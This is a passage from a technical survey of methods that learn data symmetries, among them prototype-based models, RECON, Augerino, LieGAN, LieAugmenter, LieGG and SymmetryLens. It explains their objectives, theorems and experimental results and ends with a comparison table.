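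The first stage is never perfectly invariant, so a mild version of this problem always remains. If a prototype keeps a faint trace of how the original digit leaned, the second network could use it to work out the angle and predict a distribution that is too narrow. To guard against this, Allingham and colleagues randomly transform each training image before computing its prototype, but still train the network to predict the η of the untransformed image. Any trace in the prototype then reflects the random transformation, which carries no information about that η. They average the loss over five randomly transformed copies of each image. An optional term penalises the network for giving different probabilities for the five prototypes.

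The second network also overfits easily, unlike the first. The first sees new random copies at every step, but the second has only one set of inferred parameters per image to predict. The authors therefore chose settings such as the number of flow layers and training steps by the likelihood of held-out images.

### What the SGM recovered

The clearest test uses dSprites, because Allingham and colleagues set the distributions themselves. They resampled the dataset so that each shape varied in its own way, with positions given as fractions of the permitted range:

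| Shape | Orientation | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Any angle | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Ellipse | 0° to 90° | 0.1 to 0.9, mostly near the middle | 0.35 to 0.65, mostly near the middle |
| Heart | Never rotated | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.7 to 0.9 |

The hearts resampled from the model were upright even though the first stage had trained on hearts at every angle, so the SGM had learned that hearts were not rotated. It also gave all sprites of the same shape matching prototypes. The distributions of resampled positions had the right ranges and general shapes, including the two separate bands for hearts, but their densities did not match exactly. The authors compared the distributions by plotting them and did not measure the distance between them.

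For MNIST, they rotated each digit by up to 15° either way to make the variation easier to see. The learned distribution of rotations differs from digit to digit in sensible ways. It is nearly even over the whole circle for a round 0, and has two strong peaks for a 1, since a 1 looks much the same upside down. One 9 also has two strong peaks, but the second peak is much smaller for another 9 that looks less like an upside-down 6. A 2 that resembles an upside-down 7 also has two peaks.

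The second peak for the 9 correctly describes the images, because the dataset also contains 6s and the model has no labels to distinguish the two digits. But a 9 resampled from this distribution can come out as a 6, which would be a mislabelled example if someone used it to train a classifier.

In another test, the authors rotated MNIST digits by up to 45° in either direction. The SGM learned a range about 90° wide for most digits, as expected, and the full circle for 0s. The authors compared it with LieGAN, which learns one distribution for the whole dataset. LieGAN found too much horizontal shift and the wrong range of rotation. However, the code for LieGAN's image experiments was not public, so they wrote their own version, and a better-tuned one might do better.

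The SGM also learned colour changes. The authors turned the digits red, shifted the hue of each by a random amount and multiplied its saturation by a random factor between 0.6 and 0.9. They report that the learned ranges of hue and saturation match the ones they applied, but they give the width of the hue range as 0.6π in one part of the paper and about π in another.

GalaxyMNIST, a set of 10,000 galaxy photographs, is a more realistic test. It uses eight candidate parameters for shift, rotation, scaling and colour. Resampled galaxies usually look just like real ones, but nobody knows the true distributions of these parameters for galaxies, so this shows only that the samples are plausible.

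On the PatchCamelyon tissue images, errors in the first stage carried over into the second. The true rotations in this dataset are multiples of 90°. The learned distribution was close to the true one when the prototype was rotated from the original by roughly a multiple of 90°, but closer to uniform over all angles when the prototype was off by about 45°.

### Correcting the arbitrary pose

The SGM measures every angle from a prototype whose own orientation is arbitrary. Urbano and colleagues illustrate this with 7s that lean up to 30° either way. The angles run from −30° to 30° if the prototype is upright, and from 150° to 210° if it is upside down. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is much easier to read and to compare with other digits.

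Their method, RECON, fixes this after training. It uses the invariant codes and inferred poses from Winter and colleagues' autoencoder, where each pose is the transformation that turns a prototype into its input. To correct the pose of a 7, RECON finds the training images whose codes are closest to the 7's code, averages their poses, and subtracts that average from the 7's pose. RECON needs no labels because images with similar codes usually show the same kind of object.

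Suppose three 7s lean by −30°, 0° and 30°, and the prototype leans by −100°. Rotating the prototype to match them takes 70°, 100° and 130°. Subtracting the average, 100°, removes the offset and recovers the original angles of −30°, 0° and 30°. Rotating the prototype by the same 100° makes it upright, in the middle of the range.

An ordinary average can fail on a circle. With an offset of 170°, the poses are 140°, 170° and 200°, but software that writes angles from −180° to 180° records the last as −160°. The ordinary average of 140, 170 and −160 is 50°, which is nowhere near any of them. RECON instead uses the Fréchet mean, the pose y with the smallest total squared distance to the others:

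Σ d(y, gᵢ)²,

where d is the shortest distance around the circle. At y = 170° the distances are 30°, 0° and 30°, for a total of 1,800. At 50° they are 90°, 120° and 150°, for a total of 45,000.

Urbano and colleagues considered defining the natural pose as the most common one instead. But if 7s are spread evenly over a range of poses, no pose is the most common, and a chance spike near one end could move the estimate away from the middle. Under either definition, the natural pose depends on the data, so if most of the 7s in a dataset were upside down, the natural pose would be upside down too.

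In three dimensions, the order of rotations matters, so the correction has to be multiplied on the right. Let γ be the object in its natural pose, and let Γ be the rotation that turns the prototype x̂ into γ, so γ = Γ·x̂. An input that differs from the natural pose by g is g·γ = gΓ·x̂, so its inferred pose is gΓ. Multiplying this by Γ⁻¹ gives gΓΓ⁻¹ = g, the rotation we want.

### When the correction converges

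Urbano and colleagues prove that the corrected poses approach the true distribution as the number of examples from the class grows and the differences between them other than rotation, such as handwriting style, shrink towards zero. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

The proof starts with examples that differ only by rotation. Their inferred poses are exactly the true rotations, all shifted by Γ. Because the pose network is continuous, small differences in style change each pose, and therefore the mean pose, only slightly. With enough examples, the sample mean approaches the true mean, and subtracting the sample mean removes the shift.

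The mean is stable only if the poses stay within a limited part of the group. On a circle, an arc shorter than half a turn is enough. If 0s appear equally often at every angle, every angle is an equally good mean, so a 0 has no natural pose. The recovered distribution is still correct, because an even spread around the circle is unchanged by any shift.

The theory also assumes that the examples all come from one class, which is only approximately true of nearest neighbours. Using more neighbours improves the average until they start to include other classes. On MNIST, using ten neighbours instead of five lowered the share with the right label but made the recovered ranges more accurate. The experiments used ten neighbours for images and 25 for molecules.

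RECON uses the search results from the training set as targets for two further networks, so it does not have to repeat the search for each new image. One network predicts the offset and the other predicts the range of rotation. Both are invariant to rotation, so their predictions depend on what the object is and not on how it is turned. The search took 15 seconds for 12,000 MNIST images and about 17 minutes for 174,481 molecular structures.

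An earlier approach by Urbano and Romero corrected the poses during training, using the loss term that pulls them towards zero. This works only if the true distribution has a single peak and is symmetric about it. Urbano and colleagues add that it often led to a degenerate solution in which the predicted pose is close to zero for every input, so the range of rotation is lost. Correcting the poses after training avoids this because no loss term then rewards small poses.

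### Two equal peaks

Suppose half of the poses are at 0° and half at 180°, as could happen with 8s that look the same either way up. The average squared distance from an angle y between them is

½y² + ½(180 − y)².

This is 16,200 at y = 0 and falls to its minimum, 8,100, at y = 90. The plain mean therefore puts the natural pose on its side, an orientation in which none of the 8s appear. An angle of −90° is just as good.

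Urbano and colleagues respond by capping the penalty for distant poses. Their robust mean replaces the squared distance with the Tukey biweight loss:

m(u) = (c²/6)·(1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³) if u ≤ c, and c²/6 if u > c.

For small distances u, the penalty is close to half the squared distance, u²/2. Beyond the cutoff c it is constant, so moving a distant pose further away makes no difference. With c = 45°, this constant is 337.5. At y = 90°, both peaks are beyond the cutoff and the average penalty is 337.5. At y = 0°, the penalty is zero for one peak and 337.5 for the other, for an average of 168.75. The robust mean therefore lies at one of the peaks. Since 0° and 180° are equally good, the authors suggest always starting the search from the same angle, so that it ends at the same peak each time.

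The choice of cutoff involves a trade-off. For digits spread evenly between −90° and 90°, a cutoff of 45° gives the same penalty at every angle from −45° to 45°, so the robust mean no longer picks out the middle, as the plain mean does. But in simulations with 2,000 angles, the robust mean found a peak where the plain mean landed between two peaks. The appendix on the image experiments describes the plain mean, so the evidence for the robust mean comes mainly from simulation.

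Another option is to keep all the peaks. *Orient Anything V2* (2026) describes a network that estimates which way objects in images are facing. The first version was trained to predict a single peak at the object's front, and it gave a low confidence score to objects with no unique front. The new version learns a repeating distribution with one peak for each valid front, or no peaks if there is no valid front. Multiple peaks suit a system that reports orientation, but canonicalisation has to choose one pose.

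### Recovery tests with known rotations

To test RECON, Urbano and colleagues varied the amount of rotation by class and checked whether the method could recover it without seeing the labels. On MNIST, they rotated digits 0 to 4 by up to 60° either way and digits 5 to 9 by up to 90°. On FashionMNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, they drew the rotations from bell curves with a standard deviation of 0° for the first three classes, 32° for the next three and 64° for the last four.

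The predictions were close to the true values in both tests, and the corrected prototypes were consistently upright. Three classes in the FashionMNIST test had no rotation, like the unrotated hearts. For a few very symmetric 8s, the recovered distribution also had some weight near 180°.

RECON's task is easier than the SGM's. Urbano and colleagues specified in advance whether the rotations followed a uniform distribution or a bell curve, so RECON had to learn only the distribution's width for each image, while the SGM also had to learn its shape. They suggest adding a flow like the SGM's to RECON, which would let it learn the shape too.

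The main source of error was neighbours from the wrong class. On FashionMNIST, the worst cases mixed up sneakers with ankle boots and coats with shirts. Confusing sneakers with ankle boots would have done little harm to the estimated range, because both had the same range of rotation in this test, but coats and shirts had different ranges. In an earlier test, Urbano and Romero increased the range by 18° from one class to the next. Their estimate for shirts was off, probably because the neighbours included T-shirts, which were not rotated at all.

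RECON's hardest test used molecules from GEOM, a dataset that contains many three-dimensional structures, called conformers, for each molecule. A molecule's conformers have the same atoms and bonds but are bent or twisted differently. The authors chose about 2,200 molecules with at least 64 conformers each and aligned each molecule's conformers. They then randomly assigned each molecule one of three distributions of rotations. In each distribution, the molecule spins almost freely around one axis, which tilts very little. This axis is different for each of the three distributions.

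On average, 95% of a conformer's neighbours belonged to the same molecule. Although the structures bend considerably, molecules are easy to tell apart because every conformer of a molecule has the same number of atoms of each element. Errors were not clearly related to a molecule's size or flexibility.

The results are harder to interpret. Each distribution is described by a 3×3 matrix with one entry of 100 and the rest close to zero, and the authors measure the mean squared error between the true and predicted matrices. About 80% of molecules had an error below 800, which the authors judge to be accurate from plots of the distributions. If the error is averaged over the nine entries, a matrix of zeros, which means no preferred orientation, would have an error of about 1,111. A prediction with the right axis but a strength of 15 instead of 100 would have an error of about 800. So an error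 just under 800 could still mean that the method found the right axis but greatly overestimated how much the molecule tilts. The median error was lower, at about 370.

### Detecting unusual poses

A system that has learned how far an object normally rotates can flag objects outside that range. Urbano and colleagues score an input by the negative log of its pose's probability, so an improbable pose gets a high score. To test this, they rotated MNIST digits by random angles and counted a digit as unusual if its rotation fell outside the range for its class in the training data.

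In theory, correcting the poses makes no difference, because shifting a distribution and a pose by the same amount leaves the probability unchanged. In practice, scores from corrected poses separated usual from unusual inputs better for both images and molecules. The paper attributes this to the network no longer having to learn a different arbitrary offset for each class in addition to the range.

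The image tests use a simplified score, the size of the corrected angle, which ignores the range of rotations RECON has learned for each digit. A 3 rotated by 75° is outside its range of 60° and a 7 rotated by 75° is inside its range of 90°, but both have a score of 75, so no single threshold can classify both correctly.

Urbano and Romero used the learned range to detect digits rotated outside it. With the same 60° and 90° ranges, their detector was right for 91.3% of randomly rotated digits. Always answering "unusual" would be right for around 58%, the share of such digits that are outside their range. The detector's accuracy fell to 86.5% when each of the ten digits had a different range.

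### Sixes and nines

Winter and colleagues' autoencoder gives 6s and 9s the same prototype, as the SGM does. If that prototype looks like an upright 6, the poses of the 6s cluster around 0° and those of the 9s around 180°. RECON calculates an offset for each image by averaging the poses of its neighbours. These neighbours are mostly the same digit as the image, so the offset is about 0° for a 6 and about 180° for a 9. After correcting for the offsets, Urbano and colleagues get an upright 6 and an upright 9, with the same range of rotation around each.

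This works only because handwritten 6s and 9s differ in more than orientation. If a 6 and a 9 were exact rotations of each other, they would have the same neighbours, whose poses would form two peaks half a turn apart. The robust mean would fall on the same peak for both, and RECON would rotate both digits to the same image. The codes for handwritten 6s and 9s are far enough apart to form separate groups, even though the decoder produces nearly the same prototype for both.

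### Objects in natural scenes

RECON treats the whole input as one object. This suits a digit on a black background or a single molecule, but in a street photograph, a car can turn while the road and buildings stay where they are. Rotating the whole picture cannot turn a photograph of a car facing left into one of the same car facing the camera. The background also affects the code, so the photograph's nearest neighbours may be other streets instead of other cars. The averaged poses would then be a poor guide to how cars are oriented.

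Urbano and Romero encountered a related problem with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Two photographs of dogs may show different breeds in different positions, so no rotation makes them match, and an autoencoder that compares pixels isn't trained to give them similar codes. They propose estimating a pose for each object in the scene, using features from a large pretrained image network to separate the object from the background, but they have not yet built this version.

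## Learning the transformations from labels or from the data distribution

Photographs of different dogs share a label even though they have no common prototype, and the label is enough to test a transformation. If a classifier can fit rotated photographs as well as the originals, rotation is probably a label symmetry. Another test is to transform the whole dataset and check whether the result still looks like the original. Several methods use one of these tests, and none needs a prototype.

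### Augerino

Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, starts from the six known generators for flat images and learns how far each should extend. For rotation alone, it draws an angle evenly between −θ and θ, rotates the input and runs an ordinary network f_w on the result. The prediction is the average over such draws:

f̄(x) = E[f_w(R_φ x)], with φ drawn evenly from −θ to θ.

The software computes the random angle as φ = θε, where ε is a random number between −1 and 1. All the randomness is in ε, so training can adjust θ in small steps, just as it adjusts the weights w.

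Averaging over the full circle makes f̄ exactly invariant, because an input and its rotated version have the same set of rotated copies. Averaging over a partial range doesn't guarantee invariance. With θ = 90°, the average for an upright 3 covers copies from −90° to 90°, but the average for a 3 on its side covers copies from 0° to 180°. Any invariance within the range has to come from f_w, which trains on each digit at many angles with the same label.

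### Why the training loss does not widen the range

Benton and colleagues' task with two video-game characters shows the difficulty. Upright and upside-down characters have different labels, and every character in the data is within 45° of one of these positions. Rotating a character by up to another 45° keeps it in the same half of the circle, so the network can fit the labels equally well with θ = 0°, 20° or 45°. Beyond 45°, copies of upright characters begin to coincide with copies of upside-down ones, which have a different label, and the loss rises steeply.

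Over the flat stretch, the training loss has almost no gradient in θ, so training does not widen the range. In practice, training often narrows it, because a more varied set of copies is harder to fit. The least constrained model usually has the lowest training loss, and in Augerino this is the model with no augmentation, even when augmentation would help on new data.

Augerino therefore adds a term that rewards wide ranges:

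L = E[ℓ(f_w(g·x))] − λ‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss and θ now lists the ranges for all six generators. A small λ is enough to move the range across the flat stretch, and the rising loss stops it near the edge. In the video-game task, the range settled at about 45° either way whether it started too narrow or too wide.

The learned range measures how far the characters can be rotated without making their labels ambiguous. If the characters leaned by at most 20°, the upright and upside-down copies would not overlap until θ reached 70°, and the reward would widen the range to about 70°. The SGM would instead learn the 20° range, because it models how the objects vary in the data.

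Augerino can also learn not to apply a transformation. On photographs of faces labelled with their angle of rotation, its learned range of rotations shrank to 0.003 radians, or less than a fifth of a degree. On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy with four transformed copies per image, against 92.6% for a standard fixed augmentation and 90.6% for none. With one copy, it reached 92.2%, slightly below the fixed augmentation.

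Benton and colleagues report that the value of λ hardly matters, except that very large values made training on CIFAR-10 unstable. The form of the regulariser matters more. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) presents AugNet, which places learnable augmentations in a layer of the network. AugNet found the correct angle in the video-game task with its own regulariser but missed it with Augerino's.

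### Marginal likelihood

A Bayesian approach does without the reward. Ordinary training scores a range θ by the best weights it can find. The marginal likelihood averages over all the weights that a prior allows:

p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x, w, θ) p(w) dw.

By the chain rule of probability, this equals p(y₁)·p(y₂ | y₁)·p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)·…, with the inputs and θ left out for brevity. Each factor measures how well the model predicts one training label from the labels before it. Suppose an upright 3 comes first and the same 3 on its side later. A rotation-invariant model gives the second label a high probability. A model with no invariance has learned little about sideways digits and may give it a probability of about one in ten. This quantity therefore favours wider ranges until they begin to mix up labels, while the training loss has no such preference.

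Van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) used this criterion to learn transformations for Gaussian processes, for which the marginal likelihood is comparatively easy to approximate. Benton and colleagues note that the marginal likelihood is usually intractable for deep networks. Immer and colleagues (2022) adapted the criterion to these networks with a Laplace approximation, which treats the probability around the trained weights as a bell curve. *Noether's razor* (2024), which Santos-Escriche and colleagues summarise, uses approximate Bayesian model selection to learn the conserved quantities of physical systems along with a predictor.

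### LieGAN

Augerino needs to know the generators. Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, learn the entries of the generators themselves. Their method, LieGAN, draws random coefficients wᵢ, forms the transformation g = exp(Σ wᵢLᵢ) from learnable matrices Lᵢ, and applies it to both the input x and its correct answer y. A second network, the discriminator, receives original and transformed pairs and outputs the probability D that a pair is original. The two sides train against each other:

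min over L, max over D, of E[log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(g·x, g·y))].

The matrices improve when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the transformed pairs from the originals. For digits, g does not change the label, so an upside-down 6 is still labelled "6", and the discriminator can learn that such pairs never occur in the data.

The identity transformation passes this test perfectly, so LieGAN penalises similarity between each pair and its transformed version. It also penalises similarity between the generators, which otherwise tend to converge on the same matrix.

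Passing the test with a real transformation is harder. Yang and colleagues prove that the correct symmetry group can match the data exactly if the data fill every orbit evenly, at least for transformations that preserve volume, such as rotation. Suppose the digits are tilted at angles spread evenly between −90° and 90°, and LieGAN rotates each by a random angle in the same range. A quarter of the results are then tilted by more than 90°, and the discriminator can pick them out because no original is tilted that far. If all the digits were upright, it could detect any visible rotation. The test checks for distributional symmetry, so it can reject a valid label symmetry.

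Yang and colleagues also prove a weaker result for uneven data. Under some further assumptions, generators that partly overlap with the true ones have a lower loss than generators that do not overlap with them at all. This can help guide training, but it does not guarantee that the true generators have the lowest loss. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained LieGAN on digits from the whole circle, its generator was nearly perfect, but when they used digits from only half the circle, it was less accurate and varied between runs. The same weakness may explain the spurious horizontal shift that Allingham and colleagues found with their version of LieGAN.

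LieGAN works very well on data that suit it. For two bodies in nearly circular orbits, it learned a generator with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the true rotation generator. (Cosine similarity treats each matrix as a list of numbers and is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other.) Augerino+, a version of Augerino that also learns its generators, reached only 0.488. SymmetryGAN, an earlier adversarial method, learned a single rotation by 90° rather than the generator of all rotations, but its output looked right because both have the same matrix, J.

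Yang and colleagues also tested LieGAN on a particle physics task, recognising sprays of particles that come from top quarks. The relevant symmetry is the Lorentz group, which combines rotations with boosts, the changes of velocity in special relativity. LieGAN could learn up to seven generators. It learned approximate versions of all three rotations and all three boosts, and the seventh generator was a nearly uniform scaling.

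The quantity that the symmetry preserves was calculated from these generators by finding a matrix M that satisfies LᵢᵀM + MLᵢ = 0 as nearly as possible. This matrix closely matched the spacetime metric of relativity. A classifier built on it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.0% for one built on the true metric and 93.4% for a similar network with no Lorentz symmetry. The discovery is impressive, but even the true metric improved accuracy on this task by only 0.6 percentage points.

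LieGAN did much worse in a recent comparison. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) tests methods on functions whose symmetry links two planar rotations in a fixed ratio, so a method has to find both the planes and the ratio. LieGAN's generators were 65° to 72° from the true ones, even when it searched only among rotations in five dimensions. A random rotation generator would be about 75° away on average, so LieGAN had learned very little. The paper's own method had errors below 2.5°.

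### LieAugmenter's objective

LieAugmenter, which Santos-Escriche and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, learns the generators, as LieGAN does, but tests them against the labels, as Augerino does. The person using it chooses the number of generators C and a range γ. For each training input, the software then

1. draws C coefficients evenly between −γ and γ,
2. forms g = exp(w₁L₁ + … + w_C L_C),
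3. applies g to the input,
4. repeats this until it has K transformed copies.

For images, the generators are 3×3 matrices that act on pixel coordinates, so each one can represent any mixture of shift, rotation, scaling and shear. Every matrix entry starts at 0.01. A network Ψ with no built-in symmetry makes a prediction for the original and each transformed copy.

The prediction loss uses the originals only:

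L_pred = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Ψ(xᵢ)‖².

The equivariance loss uses the copies:

L_equiv = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ ‖Ψ(gᵢⱼ·xᵢ) − gᵢⱼ·yᵢ‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For classification, cross-entropy replaces both formulas. The equivariance loss compares each prediction with the transformed correct answer rather than with the network's own prediction for the original, so a network that gave the same wrong answer to every copy would still have a high loss. If a generator moves digits out of the frame, the network cannot recover their labels, and the gradient updates both the generator and the network.

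Three regularisers complete the objective:

- The non-triviality term is the average of |cos(x, g·x)|, the cosine similarity between an input and its copy. It penalises transformations that change almost nothing.
- The sparsity term is Σᵢ ‖Lᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. It favours generators with few non-zero entries, which are easier to read.
- The overlap term is the sum of |cos(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)| over all pairs of generators. It discourages two generators from describing the same motion.

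The total is

L = α L_pred + β L_equiv + λ R_nontrivial + ν R_sparse + η R_overlap.

The rotated-digit experiment used α = 1, β = 7, λ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, with ten copies per image. It had a single generator, so the overlap term was zero. The software also rescales each generator to a fixed size after every update. At test time, the method makes predictions for the original and K new copies, undoes each transformation on the output if the task requires it, and averages the results.

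LieAugmenter doesn't require the transformed digits to look like the data. It recovered the rotation generator consistently across three runs on the half-circle digits that LieGAN had trouble with. Its accuracy on fully rotated digits matched that of oracle augmentation.

The results are sensitive to the settings, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues call the method largely robust to the choice of γ. In their tests, the cosine similarity between the learned and true rotation generators was above 0.999 for γ from 1 to 3, but averaged 0.79 at γ = 5 and 0.57 at γ = 8. They suggest that large coefficients make some rotations wrap around the circle and overlap with others, so the angles are no longer evenly spread. The learned generator also became less accurate when λ or ν was well above 0.1.

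### What the theorem guarantees

Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the objective identifies real symmetries. Let f* be the function that gives the correct answers and G its connected group of symmetries. The theorem assumes that

- every label is exactly f*(x), with no noise,
- f* is the only function available to the network that minimises the prediction loss,
- f* has zero equivariance loss for the generators in question, as it always does for L = 0,
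- small transformations never carry an input outside the set of valid inputs,
- the random coefficients cover a neighbourhood of zero, and α and β are both positive.

Then any global minimum of the population loss αL_pred + βL_equiv has Ψ = f*, and the learned generators generate a subgroup of G. If this subgroup has the same dimension as G, it equals G.

The proof begins with the choice Ψ = f* and L = 0, which minimises both losses, so every global minimum must also minimise both. Minimising the prediction loss forces Ψ to equal f*. The equivariance loss is an average of non-negative quantities, so if it is zero, every sampled transformation must be a symmetry of f*. These include all the small transformations in the learned group. Any member of a connected group is a product of small ones, just as a 90° turn is ninety turns of 1°, so the whole group consists of symmetries.

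The theorem does not guarantee that the method finds all of G. For example, the energy of a molecule does not change under rotations about three axes or shifts along three axes. A method that learned all six would have an equivariance loss of zero, but so would one that learned only the three shifts, or only the identity transformation, which changes nothing. The loss is measured only on the transformations that the method samples, so leaving out valid ones never increases it.

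The choice between these solutions depends on the regularisers. The non-triviality term rules out generators that do nothing, and the overlap term spreads the generators over different motions. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that as the weight on the regularisers shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest regularisation among those that minimise the main losses. Real training uses fixed weights, so this result is only a guide. The user also chooses the number of generators, and if it is too small, the method can find only part of the group. With two generators for rotated digits, LieAugmenter learned the same rotation twice, and with four or six the results were noisier.

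The assumption about valid inputs is also strong. If every training digit is upright, the prediction loss does not constrain the network's output on sideways digits, and a large network can memorise the right labels for the rotated copies. The equivariance loss would then be close to zero for rotation, and also for any other transformation that leaves the digits recognisable. Which one the method learned would depend largely on the regularisers. Wang and colleagues would call the symmetry in this example extrinsic.

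### Why reflections are out of reach

Exponentials cannot produce mirror reflections because a reflection has determinant −1, while the determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries, which is always positive. This limit applies to both LieGAN and Augerino.

The exponential of a single real matrix also cannot produce some transformations that involve no reflection. For example, a half turn and a map that doubles widths and halves heights are each the exponential of a real matrix, but their combination is not. For future work, Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest multiplying several exponentials to reach such cases, and adding a list of discrete transformations to reach reflections.

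### Data with no symmetry

A discovery method should also find no symmetry when none exists. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this with 50,000 random lists of five numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a different spread. They labelled each list with the output of a small network with fixed random weights, plus a little noise. Such a function should have no continuous linear symmetry.

In theory, LieAugmenter would learn to leave the data unchanged here, but the regularisers and the generator's fixed magnitude prevent this. It instead learns the allowed generator with the lowest loss. Among matrices of a given magnitude, the sparsity term is lowest for those with a single non-zero entry. If the function is about equally sensitive in every direction, all positions for that entry are equally good, and a 5×5 matrix has 50 such solutions, counting both signs.

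The experiment matched this prediction. LieAugmenter's generator was concentrated on one entry, which changed from run to run. LieGAN and Augerino+ produced dense matrices with no clear pattern. LieAugmenter's prediction error was about the same as that of a network without augmentation.

A learned generator that changes between runs is a warning sign. A single run could be misleading, because a matrix with only one nonzero entry would look like a clean discovery. Such a matrix generates a shear if the entry is off the diagonal, or a stretch along one coordinate if it is on the diagonal.

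The test may also be unsound, depending on what σ means. The paper gives the distribution of the random weights as N(0, σ) with σ = 0.01. If σ is the standard deviation, the network's outputs vary by only about 0.0004, far less than the noise of 0.01, so the labels are almost entirely noise. If σ is the variance, the outputs vary by about 0.3 and the test is sound.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that the warning can fail. The function in that experiment is unchanged by rotations through multiples of 60° but not by other rotations, so it has no continuous rotation symmetry. LieAugmenter still learned a clean generator for all rotations, and the resulting predictor had about five times the mean squared error of one with no augmentation. Drawing whole-number coefficients instead of continuous ones brought the error slightly below that of no augmentation, but choosing that option requires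 a reason to suspect a discrete symmetry.

### Reading generators from a trained network

If a network has already learned a symmetry, it may be possible to extract the generator afterwards. LieGG, a method that Moskalev and colleagues published in 2022, does this with linear algebra. If f is invariant to the motion with generator L, a tiny step along that motion does not change the output, so

∇f(x) · Lx = 0 for every x.

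For example, take f(x, y) = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y), and let L have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The condition becomes 2ax² + 2(b + c)xy + 2dy² = 0. This holds at every point only if a = d = 0 and b = −c, so L must be a multiple of J, the rotation generator.

With a real network, each data point gives one linear equation in the entries of L, and the generators are the independent solutions that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The number of these solutions gives the number of generators, and the method uses no adversarial training. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear transformations and shows that it can recover a trained model's whole connected symmetry group.

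The result describes the network, which may not have learned the task's symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues point out that a large network trained on limited data can fit its examples without becoming equivariant.

Much recent work applies similar algebra to physical systems. LieNLSD, from *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), trains a network on the system's behaviour, then searches for generators built from a fixed library of functions. It determines how many generators there are and returns them as explicit formulas. *LieDiscover* (2026) builds its library as it goes, so the user does not have to guess every useful function in advance. *A model-free method for discovering symmetry in differential equations* (2025) uses no network and estimates the derivatives directly from the data. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier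 Transforms* (2026) learns the symmetry and the predictor together, so that the predictor's invariance is known explicitly.

### Symmetries that no matrix describes

A matrix generator moves points in a simple pattern, such as a rotation or a stretch. *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2024) replaces the matrix with a small neural network that can assign any velocity to each point. To transform an image, the method moves every pixel position according to these velocities for a short time by solving a differential equation. Rotation is the special case where the point (x, y) has velocity (−y, x).

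Because the method has so much freedom, it needs a good test of whether a transformation is acceptable. For photographs, Ko and colleagues compare the features that a trained classifier extracts before and after the transformation. For a differential equation, they measure how badly the transformed solution violates the equation, so the equation has to be known. Further penalties keep the generators different from each other and stop neighbouring points from moving very differently.

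On CIFAR-10, the method could learn up to ten generators. In all three runs, the first six were the six affine ones (shifts, rotation, scalings and shear, or mixtures of them), although it was not given them in advance. The other four mainly distorted the edges of the picture. Augmentation with the learned transformations gave 94.9% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the standard hand-chosen augmentation and 92.4% for no augmentation.

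For one wave equation, the method found a small shift in time, an approximate symmetry that exact analysis would exclude. With 32 training solutions, augmenting with this shift reduced the error more than augmenting with the exact symmetries, and using both reduced it further.

*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) looks for nonlinear symmetries by using an autoencoder to convert the data into a code in which the symmetry becomes linear. LieGAN then searches for the generators of that linear symmetry. The resulting matrices describe how the code changes, which is harder to interpret than a change to the original data.

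### Learning from unlabelled data

In *SymmetryLens*, Efe and Ozakin (2025) start from raw, unlabelled data and, like LieGAN, look for transformations that preserve the distribution. They argue that this condition alone is too weak. If numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, cutting the interval into ten equal pieces and shuffling them leaves the distribution unchanged, but few people would call that a symmetry.

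SymmetryLens therefore also requires locality. A filter that responds to a small patch of a picture gives similar values when the picture shifts by one pixel, and less related values as the shift grows. SymmetryLens looks for a transformation that behaves this way when applied repeatedly. It has to learn the filter and the transformation together because each is defined in terms of the other.

In one test, each example was a row of up to 33 numbers containing bumps at random positions, and the method recovered the one-step shift. It did so just as well when the numbers were scrambled in the same way for every example, which hides the symmetry from the human eye. It also learned how to put them back in order. The test used artificial one-dimensional signals, which are very different from photographs.

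LieFlow, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues, searches a large, user-supplied group for the smaller group that the data support. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move random points gradually until they follow a target distribution. In LieFlow the points are transformations, which should end up at the true symmetries. The method handles both discrete and continuous groups. Santos-Escriche and colleagues report that its samples settle on particular symmetries only near the end of this process, which limits it on complex groups, and that nobody has yet shown that it scales to real-world data.

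### How the methods compare

Prototype matching is the only approach in the table that gives each example its own range. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* extends Augerino to give each class its own range.

| Method | What a person must specify | Labels needed? | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype matching (SGM) | The candidate transformations | No | Each example, through its prototype |
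| Augerino | The generators and how they affect the answer | Yes | The whole dataset, for one task |
| Marginal likelihood | A family of transformations and a prior | Yes | The whole dataset, for one task |
| LieGAN | The number of generators and how they act on inputs and answers | Yes, in its original form | The whole dataset |
| LieAugmenter | As for LieGAN, plus the coefficient range | Yes | The whole dataset, for one task |
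| LieGG | A trained network and a linear or affine form | Only to train the network | That network |
| LieNLSD | A library of functions | No, but it needs data on how a system changes | The whole dataset |
| Ko and colleagues | A test of validity and the number of generators | For images, to train the feature extractor | The whole dataset |
| SymmetryLens | That the symmetry is tied to locality | No | The whole dataset |
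| LieFlow | A larger group that contains the symmetry | No | The whole dataset |

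## Networks that learn how much of a symmetry to keep

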